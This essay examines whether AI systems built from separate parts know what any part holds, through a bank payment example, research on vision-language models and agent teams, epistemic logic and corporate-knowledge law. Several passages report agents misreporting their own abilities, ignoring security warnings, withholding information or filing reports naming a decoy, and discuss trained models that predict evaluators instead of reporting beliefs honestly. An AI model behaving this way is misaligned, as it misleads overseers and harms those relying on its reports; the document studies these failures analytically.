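The parts of a language model all share a residual stream. Many AI systems also connect parts through much narrower channels, such as a short message or a database search. For example, a bank might store its list of blocked firms in a database and use one model to plan payments, which starts other models to check the recipients. The planning model can then act without receiving a fact that another part of the system holds. The simplest system of this kind has two neural networks, one for images and one for language.

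### Image encoders and language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Most open models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into a form that a language model can read. The language model then processes them with the words of the question.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what someone can read directly from an encoder with what the whole model answers. They used models that pair each of four encoders with the same language model and leave the encoder's weights unchanged, so the information in the encoder was identical in both tests. In one task, the first picture has one marked point, the second shows the same scene with four marked points, and the question is which of the four matches. To read the encoder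 directly, Fu and colleagues compared its vector at the first point with its vectors at the four options and picked the most similar. These are the scores, in per cent, for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images:

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points in two views of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects, such as two animals' legs | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
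| Matching parts with the same function, such as handles | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Judging which of two objects is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the picture of a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

In the first task, the whole model scored lower with the pictures than without them, and lower than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It chose much the same letters either way, so it seems to have relied mostly on the language model's biases. The encoder's information was still present in the projector and in most layers of the language model, where Fu and colleagues could use the vectors to solve the matching tasks. When they trained one part at a time, with the same number of adjustable weights, training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

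The direct reading had an advantage because Fu and colleagues supplied the locations of the five points, whereas the whole model had to find the marks, connect them with their letters and compare them. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, removed this advantage by training probes on the position from which the model answers. In one test, Qwen3-VL-8B was shown four squiggles, one of them marked, and then the same squiggles in new places. The model picked the right copy 41 per cent of the time, and the probe 64 per cent. The gap was still 21 percentage points after adjusting for the model's preference among the letters, though a similar adjustment had worked on the small Qwen model's constant "yes".

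Zhang then removed the part of the activation that the probe read, or made it up to four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. So the right answer had reached the place where the model needed it, but the output didn't depend on it, at least in the form that the probe detected.

Photographs gave a different result. When the model had to match parts of two different objects, such as two cars, it scored 44 per cent, and the probe at the answer position did no better. But comparing the image vectors at the marked points inside the language model was 16 points more accurate than that probe, so the information was in the model but never reached the answer position. Zhang found a few attention heads that compare one image with the other. Training only those heads, about 0.02 per cent of the model's weights, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points. The wrong answers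 alone would not have shown that the squiggles and the photographs needed different repairs.

Another way to test whether a model uses information is to change the picture. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region that each question was about. Across six models and three sets of questions, the output barely changed for 40 to 97 per cent of the images. On 83 of these images, probes on the models' encoders could tell blurred from clean 72 to 79 per cent of the time, yet the models' most probable answers changed in only 2 to 11 per cent of cases. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of about 70 points. That exaggerates the problem, because a probe would score 50 per cent by guessing, and because Zhang selected the 83 images on the basis that blurring them had little effect on one of the models. A model can also be right to keep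 its answer, since a blurred dog often still looks like a dog.

A vision-language model may also fail to recall facts stored in its language model's weights when the cue is an image. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found that models recalled about half as much about something when they had to recognise it from a picture instead of reading its name. A payment model that would recall Dunn's conviction from his name might therefore miss it when given his passport photograph.

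The language model is not always the weaker component. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that, in three models with an older type of encoder, the language part could largely make up for image vectors that researchers had deliberately degraded. The gap between the information a model holds and what it uses may also be easy to narrow in some cases. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised accuracy in several model families, without any training, by masking the image so that the relevant region stood out.

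### What the parts know together

Suppose the bank's memory store has a record that account 41 belongs to a blocked firm. The model that plans payments has the bank's rule against paying blocked firms, but it has not read the record, so it pays account 41.

Two things are in question here, which gives four possibilities:

| Possibility | Fits the memory store | Fits what the planner knows |
|---|---|---|
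| The firm is blocked, and the bank forbids such payments | Yes | Yes |
| The firm is blocked, and the bank allows such payments | Yes | No |
| The firm is not blocked, and the bank forbids payments to blocked firms | No | Yes |
| The firm is not blocked, and the bank allows payments to blocked firms | No | No |

Account 41 is off limits only in the first row. The store's record is also consistent with the second row, and the planner's knowledge is also consistent with the third, so neither is enough on its own to conclude that the account is off limits. Together they rule out every row except the first.

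Logicians call this distributed knowledge: what would follow if someone put together everything that the members of a group know. Let $R_i(w)$ be the set of worlds that member $i$ cannot rule out when the actual world is $w$. In the notation of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a standard textbook by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, member $i$ knows $\varphi$ if it holds in all of those worlds, and the group $G$ has distributed knowledge of $\varphi$ if it holds in every world that all the members leave open:

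$$w\models K_i\varphi \iff v\models\varphi \text{ for all } v\in R_i(w)$$

$$w\models D_G\varphi \iff v\models\varphi \text{ for all } v\in \bigcap_{i\in G}R_i(w)$$

If $r$ is the claim that nobody may pay account 41, then $D_Gr$ is true while $K_ir$ is false for both the store and the planner. (A database doesn't know things in the ordinary sense. The logic needs only the set of worlds that fit its contents.)

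Two stronger conditions are that every member knows something, written $E_G\varphi$, and that it is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

$$C_G\varphi = E_G\varphi\wedge E_GE_G\varphi\wedge E_GE_GE_G\varphi\wedge\dots$$

Stopping the payment does not require common knowledge, only one message from the store to the planner, because the planner would then have both facts. But whether a member sends that message can depend on its information about what the others have read. For example, a checking model that has read the record may leave it out of its report because it incorrectly infers that the planner has read it too.

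Distributed knowledge is a weak condition. The store and the planner would have distributed knowledge of $r$ even if the store were in another building with no connection to the planner. The problem of logical omniscience also applies to groups. If the store's record and the planner's rule together implied the ban, but the shortest way to show this was a proof that would take a year to find, the pair would still have distributed knowledge of the ban.

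### One transplanted message and three possible answers

Suppose the store does send a message and the planner refuses to pay. The planner may have combined the record with the rule, or it may have passed on a refusal that another part of the system had already worked out. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes these two cases. He and Wu built a small language model, with 6.9 million parameters. One module reads who has each object, and another reads where each person is. The modules communicate only through a shared workspace, modelled on global workspace theory. To answer "Where is the football?", the network needs the holder from one module and the holder's location from the other.

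Researchers can't tell from a correct answer how two such modules divide the work. The first might send the name "Jeff", which the second looks up in its own memory. If the first module also had the locations, it might send "the room", and the second would only have to repeat it. Both systems would answer correctly, and both would fail if researchers cut the channel between the modules.

Copying in a message from another input often fails to separate them too. Suppose the copied message comes from a case where Bill has the football in the hospital, and Bill is also in the hospital in the current case. The answer becomes "hospital" whether the second module repeats the old answer or looks up Bill. He and Wu therefore choose the two cases so that the answers differ. In the current case, Jeff has the football and is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the other case, Bill has the football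 and is in the kitchen. They replace the first module's message with the one it wrote in the other case:

| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Relays the answer from the other case | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

Across 2,048 such cases in four trained models, 97.2 per cent of the answers were of the third kind, compared with 0.4 per cent when He and Wu changed nothing. The transplanted message worked by changing which record the second module looked up. When He and Wu restored the original lookup but left the message in place, the original answer returned in all but one case.

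The test correctly identified whether each of a set of small networks had been built to relay information or to combine it. It also distinguished two models that differed only in their training data. Both models correctly answered at least 511 of 512 new questions and failed without the workspace, but one relayed information and the other combined it. In another design, a single module read all the facts. The modules hardly used what they received from the shared workspace, and replacing those messages changed none of 2,048 answers.

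Cutting a channel can also hide the fact that a system uses it, which is the problem of backup components at the scale of whole modules. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules, so that either route was enough. With the workspace switched off, the models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, but a transplanted message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one.

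To use the test on the bank's system, engineers would need a decision with at least three outcomes, because the test makes three predictions and the planner can only pay or block. Suppose the planner can also hold a payment for review. Account 41 belongs to Ash Ltd, and the planner is instructed to pay Ash and hold any payment to Birch Ltd. The engineers transplant a message from another case, in which the account belongs to Birch and the instructions are to block Birch. The planner will pay if it ignores the message, block if it relays the other case's answer, and hold if it combines the message with its own instructions.

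Most of this evidence comes from tiny networks in made-up worlds. He and Wu also tried the transplant on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, at a point where it had written a name and had to look up that person's code in a table. The transplant raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This effect is much less complete than in the tiny networks, perhaps because the original name can reach the answer by other routes in an ordinary model.

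### Writing to memory and searching it

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Apart from what is in its weights, the planner has only what the harness puts in front of it. The fact about account 41 therefore has to survive several handoffs, starting with the decision to write it down.

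Whoever writes a note usually doesn't know which question the note will have to answer. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) measured how much more information one model has to send another as a result. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 error codes and a yes-or-no decision for each, and the other knew which code had come up. If the agent with the manual learns the code first, it needs to send only one bit. If it must write first, it needs roughly one bit per entry, because any entry might matter. With 64 entries, that is about 64 bits, compared with 7 when the code is sent first (6 for the code and 1 for the reply).

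With a limit of 64 tokens and one line for each entry, two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the manual's holder wrote first and all 100 when the error code came first. When Chu and Shen packed the decisions into a compact encoding, the whole manual fitted and the disadvantage of writing it first disappeared. An agent that takes notes for a later session is like the agent that writes before it knows the error code. For example, it may not record who owns account 41, because that may not seem important until someone wants to send money there.

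Simple rules about what to keep in memory don't solve the problem. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, studied memories shared by a group of models and found that neither a fact's rarity nor its relevance to the topic was a safe reason to keep it. The group's decision depended on the balance of evidence that remained for each option and on how the reader treated the record of which agent said what. They warn against presenting a fact as better supported because several agents stated it when those agents weren't independent. If ten notes record routine payments to account 41 and one records the block, a memory that keeps only what recurs will drop the block, and the planner will see only routine payments.

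A system can use a stored record only if its search finds it. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, a small Gemma model failed to send the error code to the agent with the manual in 32 of 50 exchanges, so it gained nothing from being allowed to ask first. The planner could fail in the same way if it searched the store for account 41's sort code but never for the account's owner.

Shared files don't reliably help agents combine information they hold separately. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents, which could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Teams with shared files usually did worse than those with broadcasts, even though they exchanged about as much information. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three models, succeeded 32 per cent of the time with shared files and 40 per cent with broadcasts.

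### Summaries of a long history

When a record of earlier work grows too long for the prompt, a harness may replace it with a summary. An accurate summary can still lose important information, because it keeps conclusions and drops the evidence for them. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the warehouse sent. There are two types, each equally likely. If asked how likely it is that the two match, each agent will correctly answer 50 per cent. A reader who sees only these answers learns nothing about whether the order was right, though the two agents have distributed knowledge of it.

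Chu and Shen measure the loss as the uncertainty that remains after reading the reports, minus the uncertainty that would remain after reading all the evidence. If $Y$ is the outcome, $P$ the reported probabilities and $U$ the evidence, and there is no other shared information, the loss is

$$\Delta_P=H(Y\mid P)-H(Y\mid U)$$

For the connectors, this is 1 bit minus 0 bits, so the reports lose all the information. In a test with more features to compare, a formula that combined the agents' reported probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the underlying specifications got all 60. But when three agents each had an independent reading of a machine's condition, the right formula recovered from their reported probabilities exactly what the pooled readings implied.

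The planner could receive the harmful kind of report. Suppose the bank deals with 20 firms and has blocked one of them. One subagent holds the name of the firm that owns account 41, and another holds the name of the blocked firm. If every firm is equally likely to own the account and equally likely to be blocked, each subagent will honestly report a 5 per cent chance that the account is blocked. A planner that reads a summary of the two reports will probably pay, even though no part of the system misjudged the risk given the information it had.

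Keeping the full text avoids this loss but gives the reader more to work through. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact form. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it could use about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and all 25 when it could use about 33,000. The model had the full manual both times, so it missed the three answers because it failed to work them out, like the chess player, and not because it lacked access to the information.

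### Tools and subcalls

A tool can supply a missing fact only if the model calls it, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often didn't call one when they needed to. An agent may also be wrong about which tools it has. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and tools had to work together. The agents ran on fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. One agent could have fetched web pages with a shell script, but it reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off. The rest of its group accepted its report and stopped trying. Some customer-service agents recorded a request as pending because a tool had issued no records, although they hadn't yet called the tool.

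A subcall adds two handoffs, since the main agent has to tell the new run what it needs and the new run has to report back. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests the first handoff by checking whether a main agent's prompts give each subagent the right information. A mistake at this stage is visible in the prompts before any subagent starts work. If the planner asks a subagent to confirm that account 41 is open and accepts transfers, the subagent may correctly answer "yes" without helping the planner.

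A multi-agent system's report can omit information that some of its agents hold. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal tasks, a lead agent listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as not reviewed because nobody had provided them. Other agents had both documents, but the lead agent hadn't contacted them, though it could have. Whether lead agents contacted anyone depended mainly on whether their instructions named the documents that others held. In larger teams, lead agents often filed their work before the replies arrived.

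An agent may receive information and still not act on it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' software tasks, a security agent marked a package as malicious and told the team to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. In another, an agent received proof of which computer an attacker had used but, following its private instructions, filed a report that named a decoy. An agent can also name the right computer in the text of a report and the wrong one in the field that software will act on. In account 41's case, the planner would write "owner blocked, do not pay" in its notes and put an instruction to pay below them.

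Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They say their study shows which failures happen, not how often. Many of their agents worked for different people or companies, some with opposed interests, so a bank's own subagents might share information more readily.

Other studies do give rates, though for older or smaller models. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven frameworks for teams of agents on over 200 tasks and classified their failures. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarises the results from more than 1,600 runs. The frameworks failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks. The most common failure was repeating a step, at 15.7 per cent, followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, at 13.2 per cent,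 which is a knowing-doing gap visible in the transcript.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same list of failures to conversations between models with four to eight billion parameters. Another model, acting as judge, found that an agent had withheld information in 18.5 per cent of the conversations. After training that rewarded useful exchanges, agents ignored their teammates less often, but the withholding rate was 18.7 per cent.

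### Groups that don't ask

Psychologists have studied the same failure in people since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups a problem now called a hidden profile. All members know some of the facts, which point to the wrong choice, and each member also knows facts that nobody else does. The group can find the right choice only by pooling those separate facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of such experiments, which found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on unshared ones, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

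*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems for language models. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. With all the facts, the agents can see that the bridge and the tunnel are both bad choices and that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the best. Each agent alone has only half of the reason to avoid one route.

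Across 15 models, groups that had to pool their facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the problems. People who had to pool their facts were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent after it, compared with 60.4 per cent for people with all the facts. On the same problems, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent after discussion, compared with 73.3 per cent when it had all the facts.

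To find out where the groups went wrong, they changed the rules of the discussion on 18 problems. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option before voting | 80.0 | 72.7 |
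| Each agent must disclose everything at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The models could clearly combine the facts once they had them, but they mostly failed to share facts that the others lacked. They didn't know which of their facts were private, and most didn't try to find out. Having an extra agent summarise the discussion helped GPT-4.1 only a little, which makes sense if the important facts never came up. Telling GPT-4.1's agents to share everything they had raised accuracy on the three original problems only to 46.7 per cent, so it was much less effective than a rule that forced them to share.

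These figures probably overstate how badly models do in general. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 problems, and Li and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-4.1 agents usually got wrong before discussion but right when given all the facts. The models date from 2025, and Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs are better evidence that newer models still fail to ask, although the runs do not show how often.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues instead conclude that agents collected nearly all the information they needed but failed to combine it. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list split among the agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a success rate of 62.0 per cent but scored 88.0 per cent on a more lenient measure of how close the agents' answers were. The lenient measure can't quite support their conclusion, because on these tasks it gives credit for answers within a certain distance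 of the truth, and an agent could come close without having heard from everyone.

Still, both studies may be right about their own tasks. An agent in HiddenBench has to combine about a dozen sentences, while an agent in *Silo-Bench* may have to sort numbers from 99 others. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell to 12 per cent on the tasks in which every agent had to exchange data with every other, and no team of 50 or more agents solved any of those. Forcing the planner to read every record would prevent the payment to account 41 if the store had ten records, but might not if it had ten million.

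### Otto's notebook and the memory store

This section has so far treated the memory store and the planner as separate members of a group, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would sometimes count a store as part of the mind that uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address from memory and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook.

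They don't extend this to every written record. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets four conditions:

- He relies on it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

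They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through someone tampering with their memory.

Whether the bank's store meets the first two conditions depends largely on the harness. If the software looks up the recipient before every payment and puts the result in the planner's prompt, the planner relies on the store constantly and gets at it easily. If the planner has to decide to search, the evidence from Shekkizhar and colleagues suggests that it will often search only when its instructions mention the record, which would make the store more like a library that Otto visits when someone reminds him.

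The third condition is almost too easy to meet, because agents that never check one another's claims accept what they read at least as readily as Otto does. A false record, such as one that an intruder added to the store, would therefore meet it as easily as a true one. The fourth condition would exclude that record, but also most legitimate ones. An employee or another model probably entered the note about account 41, and the run that plans today's payments has never endorsed it. Even a note that the same model wrote last week comes from a different run, which may have had different instructions.

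It is also less clear than in Otto's case whose mind the store would extend. Otto without his notebook is still a person with plans, habits and other beliefs. A run of the planner without its prompt and records has only its weights, and so has no beliefs about any particular payment. The store could therefore be more central to the planner than the notebook is to Otto, or it could be wrong to treat the planner as the owner of the beliefs.

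A subagent's unreported findings are a clearer case. Once the run has ended and the software has deleted its working text, the planner can't consult those findings, so they fail the first two conditions even if the subagent had proved that the firm was blocked.

Suppose the store does meet all four conditions, and the harness's automatic lookup fails only once, on the payment to account 41. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the planner believed all along that the account belonged to a blocked firm, just as Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even when his notebook is in his pocket. The planner's mistake would then resemble that of Egan's parent, who had promised to collect the children but kept working.

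## Whether the whole system knows

Whether the planner knew who owned account 41 depends partly on whether the memory store is part of the planner's mind. A regulator might instead ask whether the whole system knew that it shouldn't pay the account. The system made the payment even though it had a record that the account belonged to a blocked firm and a rule against paying blocked firms.

There are at least five ways to decide whether the whole system knows something, and they differ in which information they count. The first counts anything that any part holds. The second counts only what guided the action. The third counts what was available for some stated purpose. The fourth counts what an easy step would have brought to the decision. The fifth pools the information in all the parts and counts everything that follows from it.

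### Counting any part's information

The simplest rule is that a system knows something if any part of it does. Lewis tentatively held a similar view about people whose minds are divided into compartments. The rule is attractive for safety because a small part of a system can do something dangerous. Suppose one part designs a computer with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit, and another part recommends the design to a customer. The customer would be at risk even if the part writing the recommendation had no information about the weakness.

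*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) describes several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. One is to ask it questions. Another is to assume it has a goal and infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, a chess program's move might suggest that it expects a certain line of play to win. A third is to look at how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for some number, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime, one might say it knows the number is prime. Christiano allows the same methods for any part of a computation. A part that arranges data in memory, for example, could have beliefs about how other parts will use the data.

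He needs these beliefs to say how much an overseer should know. Let $\mathbb{E}_C$ be the expectations that someone ascribes to a computation, $\mathbb{E}_A$ the overseer's expectations, and $\mathbb{E}$ those of an observer who is judging between them. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations,

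$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_A,\mathbb{E}_C)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_A[X]\mid\Phi(\mathbb{E}_A,\mathbb{E}_C)\big]$$

Suppose $X$ is 1 if a transfer is fraudulent and 0 if it isn't. The observer learns that the payment model's middle layers put the probability of fraud at 0.9 and that the overseer puts it at 0.2. If the overseer dominates the model, the observer should also put it at 0.2. This is reasonable only if the observer expects the overseer to have already accounted for any information in the middle layers. A method of oversight is "ascription universal" if it dominates every computation, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, given resources that match the computation's complexity.

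This is a demand on the overseer. Christiano doesn't claim that a whole system believes whatever its parts believe, and he says in a comment that he assumes no fact of the matter about what a system believes. He can ascribe beliefs generously, because a silly ascription only adds beliefs that a good overseer would easily improve on. A standard that forbids knowingly causing a catastrophe must ascribe them more carefully, because each belief wrongly credited to a system could turn an honest mistake into a violation.

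The any-part rule seems to credit systems with far too much knowledge. If an expert could tell from a photograph that a passport is forged, the photograph carries that information. Under the rule, the bank's system would know about the forgery as soon as a customer uploaded the picture. It would also know everything in files that no process had opened.

Under Christiano's definition, the photograph does not count as knowing about the forgery. He requires that a reasonable ascription not do the "hard work" itself, and an expert who finds the forgery in the pixels has done nearly all of it. The unopened file is a harder case, because reading a plain sentence takes hardly any work. A defender could exclude the file on the grounds that it computes nothing and so has no beliefs, but the search program that would return the file does compute, and it would apparently know everything in its database.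 Christiano admits that he has no precise account of which ascriptions are reasonable, and calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

### Counting only what guides the action

When people say that someone knew something, they are often trying to explain what the person did. The record about account 41 does not help explain the payment, because the planner would have made the payment regardless of what the record contained. This suggests counting information as known only if it guides the action. The rule also fits a standard that tolerates honest mistakes, since a mistake made for lack of information is the clearest kind of honest mistake.

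Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use definitions that are close to this rule, although their question is how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. They describe the system's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. Some points in the graph stand for facts about the world, and others for the agent's decisions and the rewards it gets in training. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact when it decides. Every other fact is latent at that decision, so the agent can at best infer it.

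The agent's beliefs form a causal model of its own, $\mathcal{M}^A$. If $\mathbf{pa}^D$ stands for what the agent observes at decision $D$, an honest answer to a question about $Y$ is the value $y$ that the agent considers most probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid\mathbf{pa}^D)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y\mid\mathbf{pa}^D)\quad\text{for all }\hat y$$

Friedl and colleagues define the agent itself as a map from possible changes in its environment to policies. A policy gives the agent's choice for each thing it might observe. In their example, an AI weather reporter learns that a wind gauge has jammed. A capable agent stops reporting the gauge's reading of "no wind" and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

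These definitions can hardly describe information that a system holds but doesn't use. Two payment models that would act alike in every possible environment count as the same agent, even if only one of them has a fraud mark in its middle layers. The mark would change the map if it affected decisions only for borderline customers, but not if it never affected any decision. The agent's model of the world could in principle include such a mark, but Friedl and colleagues assume that agents use their models optimally, which rules out an agent that believes something relevant and ignores it. The record about account 41 would have to be either an observation that the planner uses perfectly or a latent fact that it doesn't observe. The paper doesn't discuss unused information, and its definitions leave it out because they serve another purpose.

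Friedl and colleagues' main theorem concerns evaluators who reward the answers they believe. If these evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training method that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own beliefs. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss a subtle bug in a harder one. Both kinds of agent would perform perfectly in training, but on the harder program the honest agent would report a fault and the other would call the program correct. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, then every agent that performs optimally is dishonest in this way.

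The first result means that good answers in training don't guarantee that a system will later report what it believes about a dangerous action. It doesn't show that training will go wrong, and it doesn't apply to a method that can tell the two agents apart, perhaps by examining their activations.

A developer could exploit a rule that counts information as known only if it guides the action. Suppose a screening model keeps marking orders for synthetic DNA as dangerous. If the developer stops passing its findings to the model that places orders, the rule would treat every dangerous order as an honest mistake. A defender of the rule might reply that few developers would do this, because disconnecting parts makes a system worse at its job. That is plausible when the information helps the business, as when it identifies customers who don't pay, but less so when the warnings mainly reduce sales.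 A better reply is that the developer did wrong by cutting the connection, even though the system that placed the order didn't know it was dangerous.

### Knowledge for a purpose

Elga and Rayo's access tables list what information is available to a system for which purpose. They suggest that "Did the system know?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't specify a purpose, and there may be nothing to discover beyond what the tables list. Christiano similarly says that one could ascribe two sets of beliefs to a system that answers differently in Spanish and English. On this view, the width of a line was available to Claude for breaking lines, but was available for reporting only once someone asked.

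A standard about knowledge would then have to specify what the information must be available for. It could forbid an action if the system can use the information that the action is catastrophic when choosing what to do, or if it can use that information when answering questions. Suppose a payment model identifies a transfer as fraudulent when asked, but approves it because that information isn't available when it chooses actions. Only the second version of the standard would forbid the approval.

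Whoever chooses the purpose can often decide in advance whether the system counts as having the information. A developer might choose "approving transfers to recipients identified only by name", and then truthfully report that the model had no information about Dunn's conviction for that purpose. If the purposes are narrow enough, every failure to act on information counts as not having it, which is close to Norby's complaint about fragments.

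Defenders can require broad purposes, such as making payments however the order identifies the recipient, and require developers to state them before anything goes wrong. A broad purpose will produce mixed results, because the model will have the information for some payments and lack it for others. Someone then has to choose a threshold. For facts from Wikipedia, Calderon and colleagues required a model to succeed more than half the time on each of four questions, but another researcher could reasonably have chosen two questions or ten.

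### Information that is one cheap step away

People say they know an address even if they need a moment to recall it. One could extend this to AI systems and count as known any information that an easy step, such as asking a question or querying a database, would have made available for the decision.

The legal scholar Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, develops a rule of this kind for companies. He imagines handing someone $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asking whether they have at least five dollars. They have all the information they need, but most people don't know the answer until they add the numbers and get $4.94. On his proposal, a company knows whatever any of its employees knows at work, together with any conclusion that isn't too distant from what they know. The distance depends on two things:

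- **Effort** is what it would cost the company to set up and run a system that gathers the information and puts some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. More effort means a greater distance.
- **Obviousness** is the share of comparable companies whose systems would draw a similar conclusion. A more obvious conclusion is less distant.

One query would have returned the owner of account 41, but that makes the case easy only for someone who already knows which query to make. Before the payment, the planner could have checked the owner, the owner's address, the names of its directors and hundreds of other things. Suppose that a check costs a tenth of a penny and the bank makes a million payments a day. Checking every recipient against the list of blocked firms costs £1,000 a day, while running 500 different checks on every payment costs £500,000 a day. The relevant cost is therefore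 that of a general practice that would have caught the problem, not that of a single query chosen in hindsight. Diamantis's measure of effort accounts for this because it includes the cost of the whole system.

How cheap the practice must be for the system to count as knowing should not depend on the harm at stake. We usually judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which helps us decide whether someone should have checked, not whether they knew. On that comparison, half a million pounds a day is absurd for ordinary payments, but a lab might sensibly spend a great deal on checking each order for synthetic DNA. A test based on how obvious the practice is has a similar problem. If rival banks improved their software, this bank's system could come to know who owned account 41 without itself changing.

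Diamantis can accept these results because he thinks criminal law aims to identify states that are as blameworthy as knowledge. Someone who wants to find out what a system knew needs a narrower test that ignores the stakes. The test could require that the input itself pointed to the step, that the system had the tools to take it, and that the step would have fitted within the time the system normally spends on a decision. Account 41 passes if the planner has a search tool, because the account number is in the payment order. A proof that takes a year to find fails the time requirement.

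### Pooling what the parts know

Courts have long had to decide what an organisation knows when no single person in it knows everything. In the United States, prosecutors normally have to find one employee who had all the knowledge the crime requires, but the collective knowledge doctrine lets them combine what different employees knew.

The ruling most closely associated with the doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but this bank reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of wilfully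 failing to file the reports.

The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank argued on appeal that this would let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small components and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single employee had put them together.

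The argument applies easily to AI. A bank might divide its payment system into a memory store and a planner because this is useful. It seems unfair for the bank to benefit from dividing the work and then escape responsibility because it also divided the information.

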